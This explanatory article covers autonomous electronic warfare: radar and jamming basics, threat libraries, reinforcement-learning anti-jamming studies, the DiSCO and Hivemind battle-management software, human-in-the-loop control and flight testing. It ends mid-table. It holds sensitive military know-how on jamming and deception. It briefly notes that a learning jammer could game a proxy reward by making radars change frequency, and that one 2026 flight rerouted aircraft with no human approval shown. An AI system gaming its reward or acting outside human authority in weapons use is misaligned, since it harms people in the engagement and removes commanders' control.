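# Autonomous electronic warfare and AI battle management: testing, human control and verification

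## How electronic warfare works and which decisions software can take

Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to detect, disrupt or protect radio and radar signals. Armed forces rely on these signals for most of what they do at a distance. Radar finds aircraft and guides missiles, radio carries orders, and satellite navigation gives a crew its position. A force that can jam or fake an opponent's signals can blind a missile battery without destroying it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) replaced "electronic warfare" with "electromagnetic warfare", which means the same thing and is now the preferred term in United States doctrine.

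Machines have handled part of electronic warfare for decades because a radar pulse is far too brief for a person to react to. More recently, software has begun to interpret unfamiliar signals, combine reports from several aircraft into one picture of the spectrum and act on the result. In some flight tests, including one in 2026, it did so without a person deciding each step. How much software should be allowed to do depends on the decision, and most of the relevant decisions arise in an ordinary encounter between one aircraft and one radar.

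### One aircraft, one radar

Suppose a fighter with ordinary equipment flies within 40 kilometres of a surface-to-air missile battery's radar. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), the 51st Fighter Wing at Osan Air Base in South Korea, for example, has a radar warning receiver, a jamming pod, a dispenser for countermeasures such as chaff (thin metal strips that produce confusing echoes) and an expendable decoy.

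The warning receiver provides *electronic support*, which means listening. It picks up the radar's pulses and works out what kind of radar sent them and from which direction, without transmitting anything itself. A pulse weakens with the square of the distance R it travels to the aircraft, so the signal arriving there is proportional to 1/R². The echo weakens by the same factor on its way back, so the signal that returns to the radar is proportional to 1/R⁴. A warning receiver can therefore usually detect a radar well before that radar can detect the aircraft.

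*Electronic attack* disrupts or deceives the opponent's receivers. The fighter's pod can hide the echo in noise, or it can record the radar's pulse and send back an altered copy. The component that records and replays the pulse is called digital radio frequency memory (Association of Old Crows, *EW Glossary of Terms*, 2026). If the pod delays the copy by one microsecond, the radar shows a false aircraft 150 metres behind the real one. Doctrine also counts missiles that home on radars and microwave weapons that burn out electronics as electronic attack, but jamming and deception are its routine forms.

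The radar crew now needs *electronic protection*, the measures that keep equipment working despite jamming. The radar can hop between frequencies or vary the interval between its pulses, so that the jammer's copy doesn't match the echo the radar expects. The crew can also wait for the aircraft to come closer. The jamming travels one way, while the radar's signal travels out and back, so the ratio of jamming to echo is proportional to the square of the distance (R²). At half the distance, the jamming is 4 times stronger and the echo 16 times stronger. At some range the echo is strong enough to detect through the jamming, which engineers call burn-through.

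A fighter's own jammer performs defensive electronic attack when it denies an enemy the use of the spectrum to aim a missile. People often call this protection because it protects the fighter, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff single out as a mistake. Protection covers only measures against the effects of jamming and interference. Under this definition, machines have been carrying out a form of electronic attack automatically for a long time.

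### Seven decisions in under a minute

A missile that averages one kilometre per second covers the 40 kilometres in 40 seconds. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum* reported that Karen Haigh, who wrote the book *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, told a conference panel that unfamiliar emitters (devices that send out radio energy) can kill in less than a minute. The fighter and its crew must make each decision either within that time or before take-off.

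The receiver first has to detect the signal, which it can do only while the radar's beam points at it. To identify the emitter, it then measures the signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse interval, and looks for a match in its threat library, a list of known emitters and prepared responses carried on the aircraft. The data used to build the library must also cover emitters that are not threats, or the receiver would raise the alarm over an airport radar. The Department of the Air Force sorts these data by colour: red for adversaries, grey for other foreign militaries, blue for American forces and white for commercial systems.

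The next step is to judge how dangerous the emitter is at that moment. A search radar that sweeps past every ten seconds is worth noting, but a tracking radar that holds its beam on the aircraft may mean a missile launch. A response is then chosen. For a known radar, the library already holds one, such as a particular jamming technique or a burst of chaff.

The aircraft cannot determine from a signal whether it is allowed to jam it. Commanders keep a restricted frequency list with three kinds of entry. Friendly forces must never jam "taboo" frequencies, which include international distress channels. "Protected" frequencies carry friendly traffic for a particular operation. "Guarded" frequencies are used by the enemy, but friendly forces are listening to them, so a commander has to weigh the benefit of jamming against the intelligence that would be lost. Units request permission to transmit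 in advance and receive approval as operating instructions, so most of the authorising is done before the aircraft takes off.

Once the pod starts transmitting, the crew must work out whether the jamming is succeeding. This is difficult because a jammed radar sends no confirmation. The crew can only watch for indirect signs, such as the tracking beam wandering off or the radar changing frequency. The pod's own noise may keep the warning receiver from detecting these signs, so many jammers briefly stop transmitting to let the receiver pick up signals.

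Air forces do not generally publish reaction times for equipment in service. The times below are untested order-of-magnitude estimates based on the speed of radio waves, the sweep of radar beams and ordinary human reactions.

| Step | Rough time | Who has traditionally done it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the signal | Microseconds per pulse, but up to several seconds until the beam comes round | Machine |
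| Identify the emitter | About a second if it is in the library; hours to months if not | Machine; analysts on the ground for unknown signals |
| Judge the threat | A fraction of a second to rank it; several seconds for a crew to take it in | Machine ranks, crew interprets |
| Choose a response | A fraction of a second from the library; seconds to minutes for a specialist | Machine for self-protection; an officer for jamming that covers other aircraft |
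| Authorise it | Hours or days beforehand; seconds if the crew must consent in flight | Person |
| Carry it out | Milliseconds for jamming, longer for chaff or a turn | Machine, or pilot for the turn |
| Check its effect | Seconds, and often without certainty | Crew, and analysts after landing |

Machines have long run most of this chain on their own for self-protection. Once the pilot has switched the system on, a jammer can recognise a radar on its list and transmit the response listed for it. The ALE-47, the countermeasures dispenser on the Osan fighters, selects a response and waits for the pilot's consent in semi-automatic mode, but dispenses without waiting in automatic mode.

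Air forces have long let machines jam without human approval when the emitter is known, specialists have prepared the response and the aircraft is defending itself. Haigh complained that too many people are inclined to say "we will never let AI make decisions in the field". The current dispute is over whether software may also identify a signal that is missing from the library, devise a response that nobody prepared, jam on behalf of another aircraft, or move the aircraft to jam more effectively.

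### When the library is out of date

Threat libraries have gaps partly because adversaries hold back some ways of operating their radars and radios for wartime. Doctrine calls these wartime reserve modes. They are useful because the opponent has not encountered them, so a library is likely to be least reliable on the first day of a war.

People on the ground repair it. In the Air Force's process, intelligence staff or aircrew notice a change, engineers work out how it affects each system, a reprogramming centre writes new data, and the data go out to the units. For an emergency request, the centre works around the clock and on nothing else. Urgent changes should reach the field within 72 hours, and routine ones wait for the next scheduled update. The centres do not wait for intelligence analysts to confirm that the new signal is real.

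The delay has shrunk since the Cold War, when a fix could take weeks to months because the signal had to be sent to a laboratory and the remedy sent back to the field (Breaking Defense, 2025). The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing is now responsible for most of this work in the US Air Force. Its commander at the time, Colonel Josh Koslov, said in a webcast that more than half of the 70 systems it handles could be updated in three hours or less, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force says its on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (2024). Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, on an exercise by the same wing, gives a compatible count of over 30 systems, which had customarily been updated quarterly. Both figures describe the wing's own performance.

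A faster route is to send the update to an aircraft already in the air. Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a proof-of-concept test in which an E-3G, a large radar surveillance aircraft, received and processed new data within minutes. Companies also promise faster analysis. L3Harris, an American defence manufacturer, says that its DiSCO system "turns months of data analysis into minutes". Colonel Larry Fenner, a later commander of the wing, looked for such tools at an electronic warfare trade show but was "not sold yet", he told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

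Three hours is still 270 times as long as the missile's flight. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Air Force's Air Combat Command, concludes that systems need to evaluate the environment, detect the adversary's activity and put together a response "at least on the order of seconds to minutes". No process that runs through a laboratory on the ground will be that fast. The study recommends that the Air Force immediately start developing software that adapts on board during the mission.

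### Automatic, autonomous and learning systems

An *automatic* system applies fixed rules, such as "if the signal matches entry 212, transmit technique 7", so its designers can list every response in advance. An *autonomous* system has a goal and some freedom in how to reach it. If told to get past a missile battery, it might jam, turn away or stay silent, depending on how much fuel is left and where the other aircraft are. Its designers know the options but may not be able to predict which one it will choose.

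A *learning* system derives its rule from data, either before the flight or during it. Engineers can train a program on recorded signals, freeze it and load it before take-off. It may misjudge an unfamiliar signal, but its rule will not change in flight. A program that keeps learning in the air can develop responses that no one has tested.

Learning and autonomy are separate properties. A frozen classifier, which no longer learns after training, can feed a fully automatic jammer, and an autonomous planner can work entirely from rules that people wrote. *Cognitive electronic warfare* usually means electronic warfare in which software learns or infers a response to signals missing from its threat library. Vedula and colleagues reserve the term for machine learning that lets an aircraft adapt and counter threats in flight. Haigh is similarly strict, requiring situation assessment, decision-making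 and learning together. Advertisers use the term more loosely, so a "cognitive" jammer may be a frozen classifier attached to a conventional library.

### Who decides, and when

If a second fighter and an uncrewed aircraft with a jammer join the first fighter near the same missile battery, all three detect the radar from different directions, and its position is where their bearings cross. Someone has to combine their reports and decide which aircraft listens, jams, moves or keeps quiet, a task called *electromagnetic battle management*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as monitoring, assessing, planning and directing operations in the spectrum, and count staff and procedures as part of the system along with the software. Much of the work is keeping friendly systems from interfering with each other, since a jammer that jams the radar may also cut off the second fighter's radio. L3Harris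 markets DiSCO for this purpose, and the company's *Electronic Warfare Capabilities Must Evolve at The Speed of Battle* presents it as a way to coordinate a network of sensors and jammers on many platforms.

*Mission autonomy* concerns how the uncrewed aircraft itself moves. An autopilot would hold the set course even if it led into the missile's range. Mission-autonomy software works toward a goal, such as keeping the radar jammed until both fighters are past, and replans the route when the radar moves or a second one starts up.

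Suppose the software on the uncrewed aircraft has identified the radar and could jam it. With a *human in the loop*, the software proposes a technique to an operator and waits for approval. If the operator is busy or the radio link is down, the aircraft doesn't jam the radar, and the fighters fly on without cover. With a *human on the loop*, the software starts jamming at once while the operator watches a display and can stop it. If the operator is busy or cut off, the jamming continues. The two arrangements can look the same when the operator is available and the link works, but they differ in what the software does when the operator doesn't respond.

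Under *delegated authority*, a commander makes the decision before take-off. The commander might permit the software to jam two named types of radar, inside a marked area, between 0200 and 0300, and never on a taboo frequency. The software needs no further approval within those limits, but must ask or refrain outside them. Delegation can be combined with a human on the loop. The military already writes limits of this kind for human operators, such as the restricted frequency list. Software can easily check a frequency against a list, but a condition such as "only if the gain outweighs the lost intelligence" is much harder to delegate.

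### Verification, validation and the kinds of testing

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that it does what its users need. If a specification requires the warning receiver to name any of 300 listed emitters within a second, a laboratory can verify this by playing it all 300 signals. But if the missile battery then switches to a wartime reserve mode that is not on the list, the receiver may meet its specification and still be of no use to the pilot. Verification is also harder for a learning system, because engineers cannot easily specify in advance the correct answer to a signal that nobody has yet recorded.

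*Development testing* takes place while engineers are still building and correcting the system, and the developer's staff usually run much of it. Facilities for testing electronic warfare systems range from computer simulations to open-air ranges, with hardware-in-the-loop simulation and anechoic chambers in between. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation is a ground test in which real equipment runs against simulated signals. An anechoic chamber has walls that absorb radio waves, so a jammer can transmit at full power without anyone outside picking it up. The Association of Old Crows abbreviates hardware-in-the-loop to HITL, which can cause confusion because writers on autonomous weapons use the same abbreviation for "human in the loop".

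In *operational testing*, military users who did not design the system operate the finished version under realistic combat conditions, against opponents whose actions are unscripted. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014) requires representative spectrum conditions even during development testing, but it assigns oversight of operational evaluation to a separate official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who must judge whether a system is effective and suitable in service. A manufacturer's demonstration at an exercise does not amount to that judgement.

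## How software interprets signals and coordinates a response

The fighter's warning receiver usually picks up several radars at once. Near a busy coast, pulses from air traffic radars, ships, weather stations and the missile battery all arrive in one jumbled stream. Software has to sort the pulses by emitter, identify the emitters and choose a response. If several aircraft are flying together, it also has to coordinate their responses. Early mistakes affect the later steps. If the software misidentifies a radar, it chooses the wrong jamming technique and marks the wrong area of the map as safe.

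### Sorting pulses and naming the emitter

The receiver records each pulse's time of arrival, frequency, length, strength and direction. Pulses that share a direction and a frequency probably came from the same transmitter. When two radars are too similar in direction and frequency, the timing of their pulses can separate them.

Suppose one radar transmits every 700 microseconds and a nearby one every 1,000. Their pulses reach the aircraft at 0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,200, 2,900 and 3,000 microseconds. The gaps between consecutive pulses (100, 700, 200, 500 and so on) show no obvious pattern, so the software subtracts every arrival time from every later one and counts how often each difference occurs. A difference of 700 occurs four times. Differences of 1,000 and 1,400 occur three times each, but 1,400 is twice 700, so it does not indicate a third radar. The software can then assign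 each pulse to one of the two radars.

The method depends on regular radar pulses. If a radar varies the interval between pulses at random, the repeated differences disappear. If it also changes frequency, its pulses may appear to come from several transmitters. Some designs change frequency even within a pulse. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) simulate a radar that divides each pulse into four parts and sends each part on one of three frequencies, which gives it 81 possible pulses.

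Once the pulses are sorted, the software looks for a match in the threat library. Suppose the library lists the battery's tracking radar at 9.2 to 9.4 gigahertz with a pulse interval of 690 to 710 microseconds. If the crew switches to a wartime mode at 9.6 gigahertz with a random interval, that entry no longer matches. The receiver then reports an unknown signal or, if the entry for some harmless radar is broad enough to match, misidentifies the signal as that radar. The second result is worse because nobody will look for the error.

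A *classifier*, a program trained on labelled recordings, copes better than fixed ranges do with noise and missing pulses, but not necessarily with radars it wasn't trained on. The usual design gives a score to each emitter in its training data and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent. With three known emitters, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent. A radar outside the training data also gets three percentages that add up to 100, and one of them may be high. Designers can add an "unknown" answer, for example by rejecting any match below 90 percent, but then the receiver also rejects familiar radars when their signals are faint. The aircraft also still needs a way to respond to a radar classified as "unknown".

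### DARPA's attempts to do without the library

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, took on this problem in two programmes. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) was meant to generate countermeasures automatically, in flight, against radars that were new or that adapted to jamming. DARPA argued that prepared countermeasures were losing effectiveness as programmable digital radars replaced fixed analogue ones. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) was meant to do much the same against radio communications.

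DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project began in 2013, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy looks to defeat enemy radars with AI*. Its contractors included BAE Systems and Leidos. In November 2016, DARPA added $13.3 million to BAE's contract, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016). This brought the company's total to $35.5 million. BAE said that it had already characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, in which the simulated radar reacts to the jamming. Mönch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* reported that the next phase was meant to prepare the technology for fifth-generation combat aircraft.

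The clearest sign of a transition came when the US Navy announced that it intended to select Leidos's ARC software for the F/A-18 Super Hornet, its main carrier-based fighter. L3Harris had by then run the Leidos algorithms on its own equipment in a hardware-in-the-loop test, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Leidos to develop electronic warfare (EW) adaptive radar countermeasures software*. The Navy's intention and the laboratory test are real progress for a research programme, but they don't establish that ARC has ever defended an aircraft in service. BLADE's outcome is much less clear.

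### Learning by trial and error

Software that has no prepared response must find one, and most recent papers use *reinforcement learning*, which trains software by trial and error. The *state* is what the software knows about its situation. An *action* is something it can do, the *reward* is a number that scores the result, and the *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

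A simple example is a radio with four channels and a jammer that can cover one channel at a time. The state is the channel the radio used last, and the actions are the four channels it could use next. A message that gets through scores +1 and a jammed one scores −2. The jammer is a simple follower that has an 80 percent chance of jamming the channel the radio has just used, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random.

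The radio keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, starting at zero. After every message it moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward it received. Say it stays on channel 2 and is jammed: the estimate for staying falls from 0 to −0.2. It then hops to channel 3 and gets through, so the estimate for that hop rises from 0 to 0.1, and to 0.19 the next time the same hop succeeds. After many messages the estimates settle near the true averages:

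- Staying: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4
- Hopping: 14/15 × 1 + 1/15 × (−2) = 0.8

The radio learns to hop every time. (A full algorithm also counts the value of the state that an action leads to. All four channels are alike here, so that wouldn't change the choice.)

This training doesn't favor any particular order of channels, so a radio that settles into the order 1, 2, 3, 4 does as well as any other. If a jammer that counts the radio's past hops and jams the most likely next channel replaces the follower, it soon predicts every hop, and the radio's average falls from 0.8 to −2. The safe policy is to choose among all four channels at random. The jammer then hits a quarter of the messages whichever channel it jams, and the average is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. This is well below 0.8, but no jammer limited to one channel can push it lower. A policy that does very well against the opponent it was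 trained on can therefore do very badly against another.

### A drone radio with sixteen channels

*Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026) simulates a larger version of this game, in which a drone's radio has 16 channels and faces a jammer that counts its hops. The radio learns with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The network takes the current channel as input and outputs 16 values, one for each possible next channel. Grekhov and colleagues consider it small enough to run on a small drone's processor. The rewards are roughly +1 and −2, plus a small bonus for using the channels evenly.

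In training runs of up to 1,500 hops, the radio avoided the jammer on 96.3 percent of hops when the jamming was 1.2 times as strong as the signal, and on 97.3 percent when it was half as strong. Grekhov and colleagues conclude that the radio learned to hop almost uniformly at random, so the jammer could do no better than guess among the 16 channels.

The numbers don't fit that explanation. A radio that hops at random needs no training and avoids a guessing jammer on 15 of every 16 hops, or 93.75 percent. The trained radio did better, with a logged success rate of 93.00 percent after 600 hops and 96.86 percent after 1,400. If these are running totals, as they appear to be, the jammer hit 42 of the first 600 hops but only 2 of the next 800, where guessing would have hit about 50. Presumably the jammer always attacked the channel it considered most likely, and the radio had learned which one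 that would be. Exploiting one jammer's rigidity is a good result, but a much narrower one than the "virtually invulnerable" communication described in the paper's conclusions.

The bonus for using all the channels doesn't support the broader claim either, because a radio that runs through channels 1 to 16 in order and starts again uses them all equally and is completely predictable. The paper is also inconsistent about the jammer, which counts hops in one description but in another follows the radio, returning to its last channel 80 percent of the time. The paper also says that the system needs no shared key or synchronisation, but without either, the receiver wouldn't know which channel to listen on unless it monitored all 16.

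### A radar that models its jammer

Trial and error is slow, and the fighter in the earlier example had 40 seconds. Liu and colleagues address this time limit, again from the defender's side. Their radar picks one of its 81 pulses and receives a penalty between 0 (a clear echo) and 1 (a useless one). It keeps a probability for each pulse. After each round, it multiplies every probability by e^(−η × penalty), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescales them so that they add up to one. If η is 0.5, a pulse with penalty 1 keeps 61 percent of its probability before rescaling, and a pulse with penalty 0 keeps all of it.

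The radar can directly measure the score of only the pulse it sent, not the other 80 it could have sent. Liu and colleagues observe that the received signal also shows which frequencies the jammer used. The radar can therefore calculate how each of the other 80 pulses would have scored against the same jamming, so one trial gives scores for all 81. A further version records what the jammer did after each pattern of recent exchanges and uses that record to prepare for its next move.

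They compared these two methods with a deep Q-network and with Exp3, a standard algorithm that uses only the score. The simulated radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, so dividing the number of pulses each method needed for a consistently usable signal by 1,000 gives the time it took in seconds.

| Jammer | Exp3 | Deep Q-network | Uses the jammer's frequencies | Also predicts the jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
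| Same mix of frequencies throughout | 9,000 pulses (9 s) | 40,000 (40 s) | 1,500 (1.5 s) | 8 (0.008 s) |
| Fixed rule based on the last two pulses | Not reached | 200,000 (over 3 min) | Not reached | 1,200 (1.2 s) |
| Weighted random choice based on the last two pulses | Not reached | 1.2 million (20 min) | Not reached | 2,200 (2.2 s) |

A general-purpose learner that needs 20 minutes is no use in an engagement that lasts less than one minute. The method that predicts the jammer is easily fast enough, but its speed depends on assuming that the jammer follows a fixed rule based on a short history. If the jammer changes its rule during the engagement, the radar's record is out of date. The threat library has the same problem, but for three days instead of two seconds. That is a big improvement, though how big depends on how often a real jammer would change its rule, which a MATLAB simulation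 cannot establish.

### Why a jammer gets weaker feedback

A radio can request an acknowledgment from the receiver, and a radar can measure its own echo. Simulated defenders often get even more information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks* (Abdolkhani, Abdel Khalek and Hamouda, 2025) describes a battery-powered radio that can't switch channels. In each time slot, it either transmits or recharges from the radio energy around it. The jammer attacks at random intervals, but the model lets the radio sense at the start of each slot whether the jammer is on, which makes the choice much easier. In simulations, the radio learned when to send and when to wait.

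The jammer gets no confirmation from the radar, so it cannot measure its reward directly. ARC faced this problem from the start. Its software had to use signals observable over the air to assess whether a countermeasure was working, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Leidos moving to systems development in electronic warfare (EW) effort*.

An example with invented figures shows how much time this can take. Suppose an enemy tracking radar loses the aircraft within two seconds in 60 percent of cases when the jamming works, and in 30 percent of cases when it doesn't, because the aircraft turns or the radar makes a mistake. If the jamming was as likely to work as not, one such loss raises the probability that it worked to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67 percent. Five losses in a row would raise it to 97 percent if each were independent, but they would also use up ten of the 40 seconds,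 and the jammer may have tried only one technique by then.

If a learning jammer treats a radar's change of frequency as proof of success, it will learn to make radars change frequency, whether or not this protects the aircraft. Defensive papers therefore provide limited evidence about electronic attack, because the reward in the simulations is correct by design.

### From several bearings to a location

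When aircraft locate a radar by crossing their bearings, the accuracy depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the radar is 40 kilometres ahead and each receiver's bearing is typically off by one degree. If the aircraft are 20 kilometres apart, the estimated position is typically wrong by about half a kilometre sideways and 2 kilometres in distance. If they are only 5 kilometres apart, the bearing lines are nearly parallel and the error in distance grows to 8 kilometres.

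Two aircraft and two radars produce as many as four crossings, of which two are false. A third aircraft usually shows which are real, because its lines pass through the real positions and miss the false ones. Recognition also helps, because if the software has identified one line as coming from a search radar and another from a tracking radar, it won't cross them.

A battle management system collects these estimates in a shared picture that shows each radar's position, margin of error, probable identity and time of last contact. The time matters because mobile missile launchers may have moved since then. When two aircraft report the same radar, the system gives more weight to the more accurate report.

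The next step is to turn a map of radars into a map of danger. Cai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, provide usable mathematics for this, although they work on the opposite problem of where to place radars so that jamming leaves as few gaps as possible. In their model, the probability that a radar detects an aircraft at a given point is

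P = F^(1/(1+S))

where F is the radar's false alarm rate and S is the strength of the echo divided by the strength of the noise or jamming. With a false alarm rate of one in a million, a ratio of 19 gives a 50 percent chance of detection. Jamming that cuts the ratio to 9 brings this down to 25 percent. Where the coverage of several radars overlaps, at least one of them detects the aircraft with probability 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, so two radars at 25 percent each make 44 percent together.

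A *safe zone* is then the set of points where the combined probability stays below some limit. Jamming can enlarge the zone, so decisions about who jams and where to fly can't really be made separately, even though a crew would traditionally have treated them as two jobs.

The calculation itself takes time. Cai and colleagues sampled a strip of 20 by 120 kilometres every 100 metres, which makes 240,000 points, and one evaluation took about 15 seconds. They trained their network on a coarser map with about a fiftieth of the points. They report that the trained network placed radars about 7,000 times faster than conventional search methods, with comparable coverage. These were numerical experiments too, and the slow training was done beforehand. Software for an aircraft could likewise be trained on the ground, with only the trained result applied in flight.

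Route-planning software divides the map into cells, gives each a score for distance and danger, and searches for the path with the lowest total. Suppose the direct route crosses five cells with a 10 percent chance of detection in each, and a detour crosses eight cells with a 1 percent chance in each. If the chances are independent, the total risk of detection is 41 percent on the direct route and 8 percent on the detour. Whether the detour is worth the fuel depends on the weight given to danger, which somebody has to choose.

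Earlier errors also carry over into the planned route. If the radar's estimated position could be off by 2 kilometres, the planner has to widen the danger area. If the classifier mistook a long-range missile battery for a short-range one, the whole detour may lie within the battery's range even though the display shows it as safe.

### What DiSCO and Hivemind each do

L3Harris's DiSCO handles the signals, while Hivemind, a mission-autonomy program from the American company Shield AI, handles the flying.

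L3Harris' product sheet, *Distributed Spectrum Collaboration and Operations (DiSCO™)* (2024), describes how data moves through the system. Sensors send data to an "edge node", a computer on or near the aircraft. The node translates the data into a common format, puts urgent items first, applies machine learning and labels each item with its security classification. A separate gateway controls what may pass between networks of different classification, and the data then reach a cloud system that distant headquarters can use. Sensors from other manufacturers can also connect. In 2025, the company connected one built in Britain (L3Harris, 2025).

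DiSCO therefore has a fast loop, in which the edge node recognises the signal and the response can stay local, and a slow loop for signals it doesn't recognise. In the slow loop, people on the ground can use the cloud data to develop a jamming response and send it back. According to the product sheet, DiSCO cuts the time to counter an unknown signal by a factor of 720, which would turn a 30-day month into one hour. That would be remarkable if independently confirmed, but the slow loop could still only help the next mission.

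Hivemind is a family of products. According to Shield AI's *Hivemind Enterprise*, Pilot supplies ready-made behaviours, including tracking objects, working in a team, and planning tasks and movement. Engineers use the Forge tools to design and test the software, and Commander links the aircraft to an outside command system. Shield AI's *Hivemind Solutions* also lists run-time assurance, a separate monitor of the autonomous software's behaviour.

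The two companies announced the pairing in February 2025, aiming to have uncrewed aircraft manoeuvre physically and in the spectrum at the same time (L3Harris (2025)). In the ground simulation that L3Harris (2026) described the following March, DiSCO merged reports from several uncrewed aircraft into one picture of the spectrum, and the aircraft running Hivemind used it to find safe zones and manoeuvre. In the flight test of July 2026, Hivemind ran on board an uncrewed aircraft called Green Wolf. According to L3Harris (2026), Hivemind took threat data from DiSCO and rerouted the aircraft that followed. Jamming needs a third component, a transmitter such as Deceptor, a small payload that L3Harris used to jam from drones in a US Army experiment (L3Harris (2026)). The AI in these demonstrations is therefore several programs from two companies, and a failure in one may show up only in the behaviour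 of another.

### Where a person could approve or veto

L3Harris names planners, operators, analysts and battle managers as DiSCO's users. At the Talisman Sabre exercise in Australia in 2025, the exercise commander used its output to identify priority targets (L3Harris (2025)). In an earlier account, the company says its AI tools "assist with analysis and decision making" (L3Harris). In the 2026 pairing, the same kind of output went to route-planning software instead of a commander. L3Harris says the rerouting happened without human input, and its account of the flight does not mention anyone approving a route.

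The architecture would allow such a step in several places.

| Point in the chain | What a person could do | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels an unfamiliar signal | Accept the label, correct it or mark it as unknown | Other aircraft get no warning, or treat the signal as hostile by default |
| The software draws a safe zone | Set the acceptable risk before take-off, or redraw the zone in flight | Aircraft rely on the old zone |
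| The software proposes a new route | Approve it, or veto it within a few seconds | Aircraft circle, turn back or keep to the old route |
| The software selects a jamming technique | Approve it, or limit the software beforehand to a list | The aircraft it should protect have no cover |
| The ground sends a new response | Test it and release it to the aircraft | Aircraft use the existing library |

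Some of these steps tolerate delay much better than others. Headquarters can take an hour over a library update without endangering an aircraft already in the air, since the update would have come too late for it anyway. An uncrewed aircraft outside missile range can circle while an operator reviews a route. But when a radar is already tracking a fighter, there is almost no time to approve jamming to protect it, so delegated authority matters most in that case.

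The information shown to the operator also matters. An operator who receives a finished route and a green safe zone can check that the route stays inside the zone, but the software will almost certainly have got that right. The mistake most likely to kill someone is a wrong label from the classifier. To catch it, the operator would have to see that the classifier's confidence was 67 percent and what the other candidates were, and would need enough training to know what that implies for the edge of the zone.

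## What has been tested in flight

Engineers normally test mission-autonomy software in stages. They start with a computer simulation, then connect the software to real equipment on the ground. Next they fly it with a safety pilot aboard or over a closed range, and finally they fly several aircraft against real emitters. L3Harris and Shield AI have announced a ground simulation and a flight test of their combined software but have released very few results. The US Air Force and DARPA have published much more about AI that flies fighters. Flying a fighter is a different task from interpreting radar signals, but the safety rules and the reporting are worth comparing.

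### What each stage can reveal

A simulation can test software against the same missile battery thousands of times overnight. This is the cheapest way to find planning errors, such as a route that leaves too little fuel to get home. But a simulated radar does only what its programmers thought of, and software that trains in a simulation learns only what the simulation rewards. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, an AI agent (the program that controls the aircraft) beat a human pilot in all five simulated fights. The Washington Times (2024) reported that nobody had yet trained the agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

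Hardware-in-the-loop simulation adds real equipment, such as the receiver, the computers and the data links. It can reveal that two programs use different units, or that a message arrives too late. If a new route takes two seconds to reach an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second, the aircraft flies 400 metres before receiving it. The signals still come from a generator, usually through a cable, so they don't bounce off hillsides and the aircraft's own wing doesn't block them in a turn.

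The target in a test flight may exist only as a data file, and so may the radar signals, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. This is sensible practice because it lets engineers study one problem at a time, but it means that "flight test" can describe a real aircraft reacting to a simulated radar.

Early flights also follow strict rules. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) sets out rules for a neural network that would fly one aircraft in formation with another. A human pilot flies into and out of the test range, and the network has control only in between. The aircraft stay within a band of altitudes that keeps them clear of the ground, and far enough apart for a safety pilot to recover from a mistake. They fly only in weather good enough to navigate by sight. Engineers plan every scenario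 and run it in simulation before the flight. These rules make the test safe partly by removing surprises, which a jammer would have to deal with in wartime.

The last stage uses several aircraft and real emitters, which makes unexpected problems possible again. One aircraft's jamming may drown out another's receiver, or one wrong label may send the whole group the wrong way. The emitters' operators can also turn the emitters off, move them, or jam the links between the aircraft. Most commercial firms cannot get access to test areas with realistic field conditions, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025). The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, wants to improve their access.

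Some manufacturers prefer to shorten the sequence. Losey (2025) reported in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that the American company Anduril said it would fly its new drone wingman semi-autonomously from the first flight, which would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing. That may well save months, but if a new aircraft with new software behaves oddly, engineers have to work out which of the two is at fault.

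### The DiSCO and Hivemind trials

L3Harris took DiSCO to several exercises before pairing it with Hivemind. At Valiant Shield, an American exercise in the Pacific, DiSCO shared radio signal data in real time, according to L3Harris (2024). For Talisman Sabre the following year, L3Harris connected an aircraft and two small uncrewed boats, which detected radars on ships. At a London arms fair that September, L3Harris combined live radar data from New Jersey with communications data from London, some of it prerecorded. By the company's account, these trials mainly involved collecting and sharing information.

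The three trials of 2026 went further, because L3Harris described each of them as autonomous electronic warfare.

| | Ground simulation, February | US Army experiment, announced 14 April | Flight test, announced 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft with Hivemind, plus a Green Wolf | Several uncrewed aircraft of unstated type | A Green Wolf with Hivemind, plus other uncrewed aircraft |
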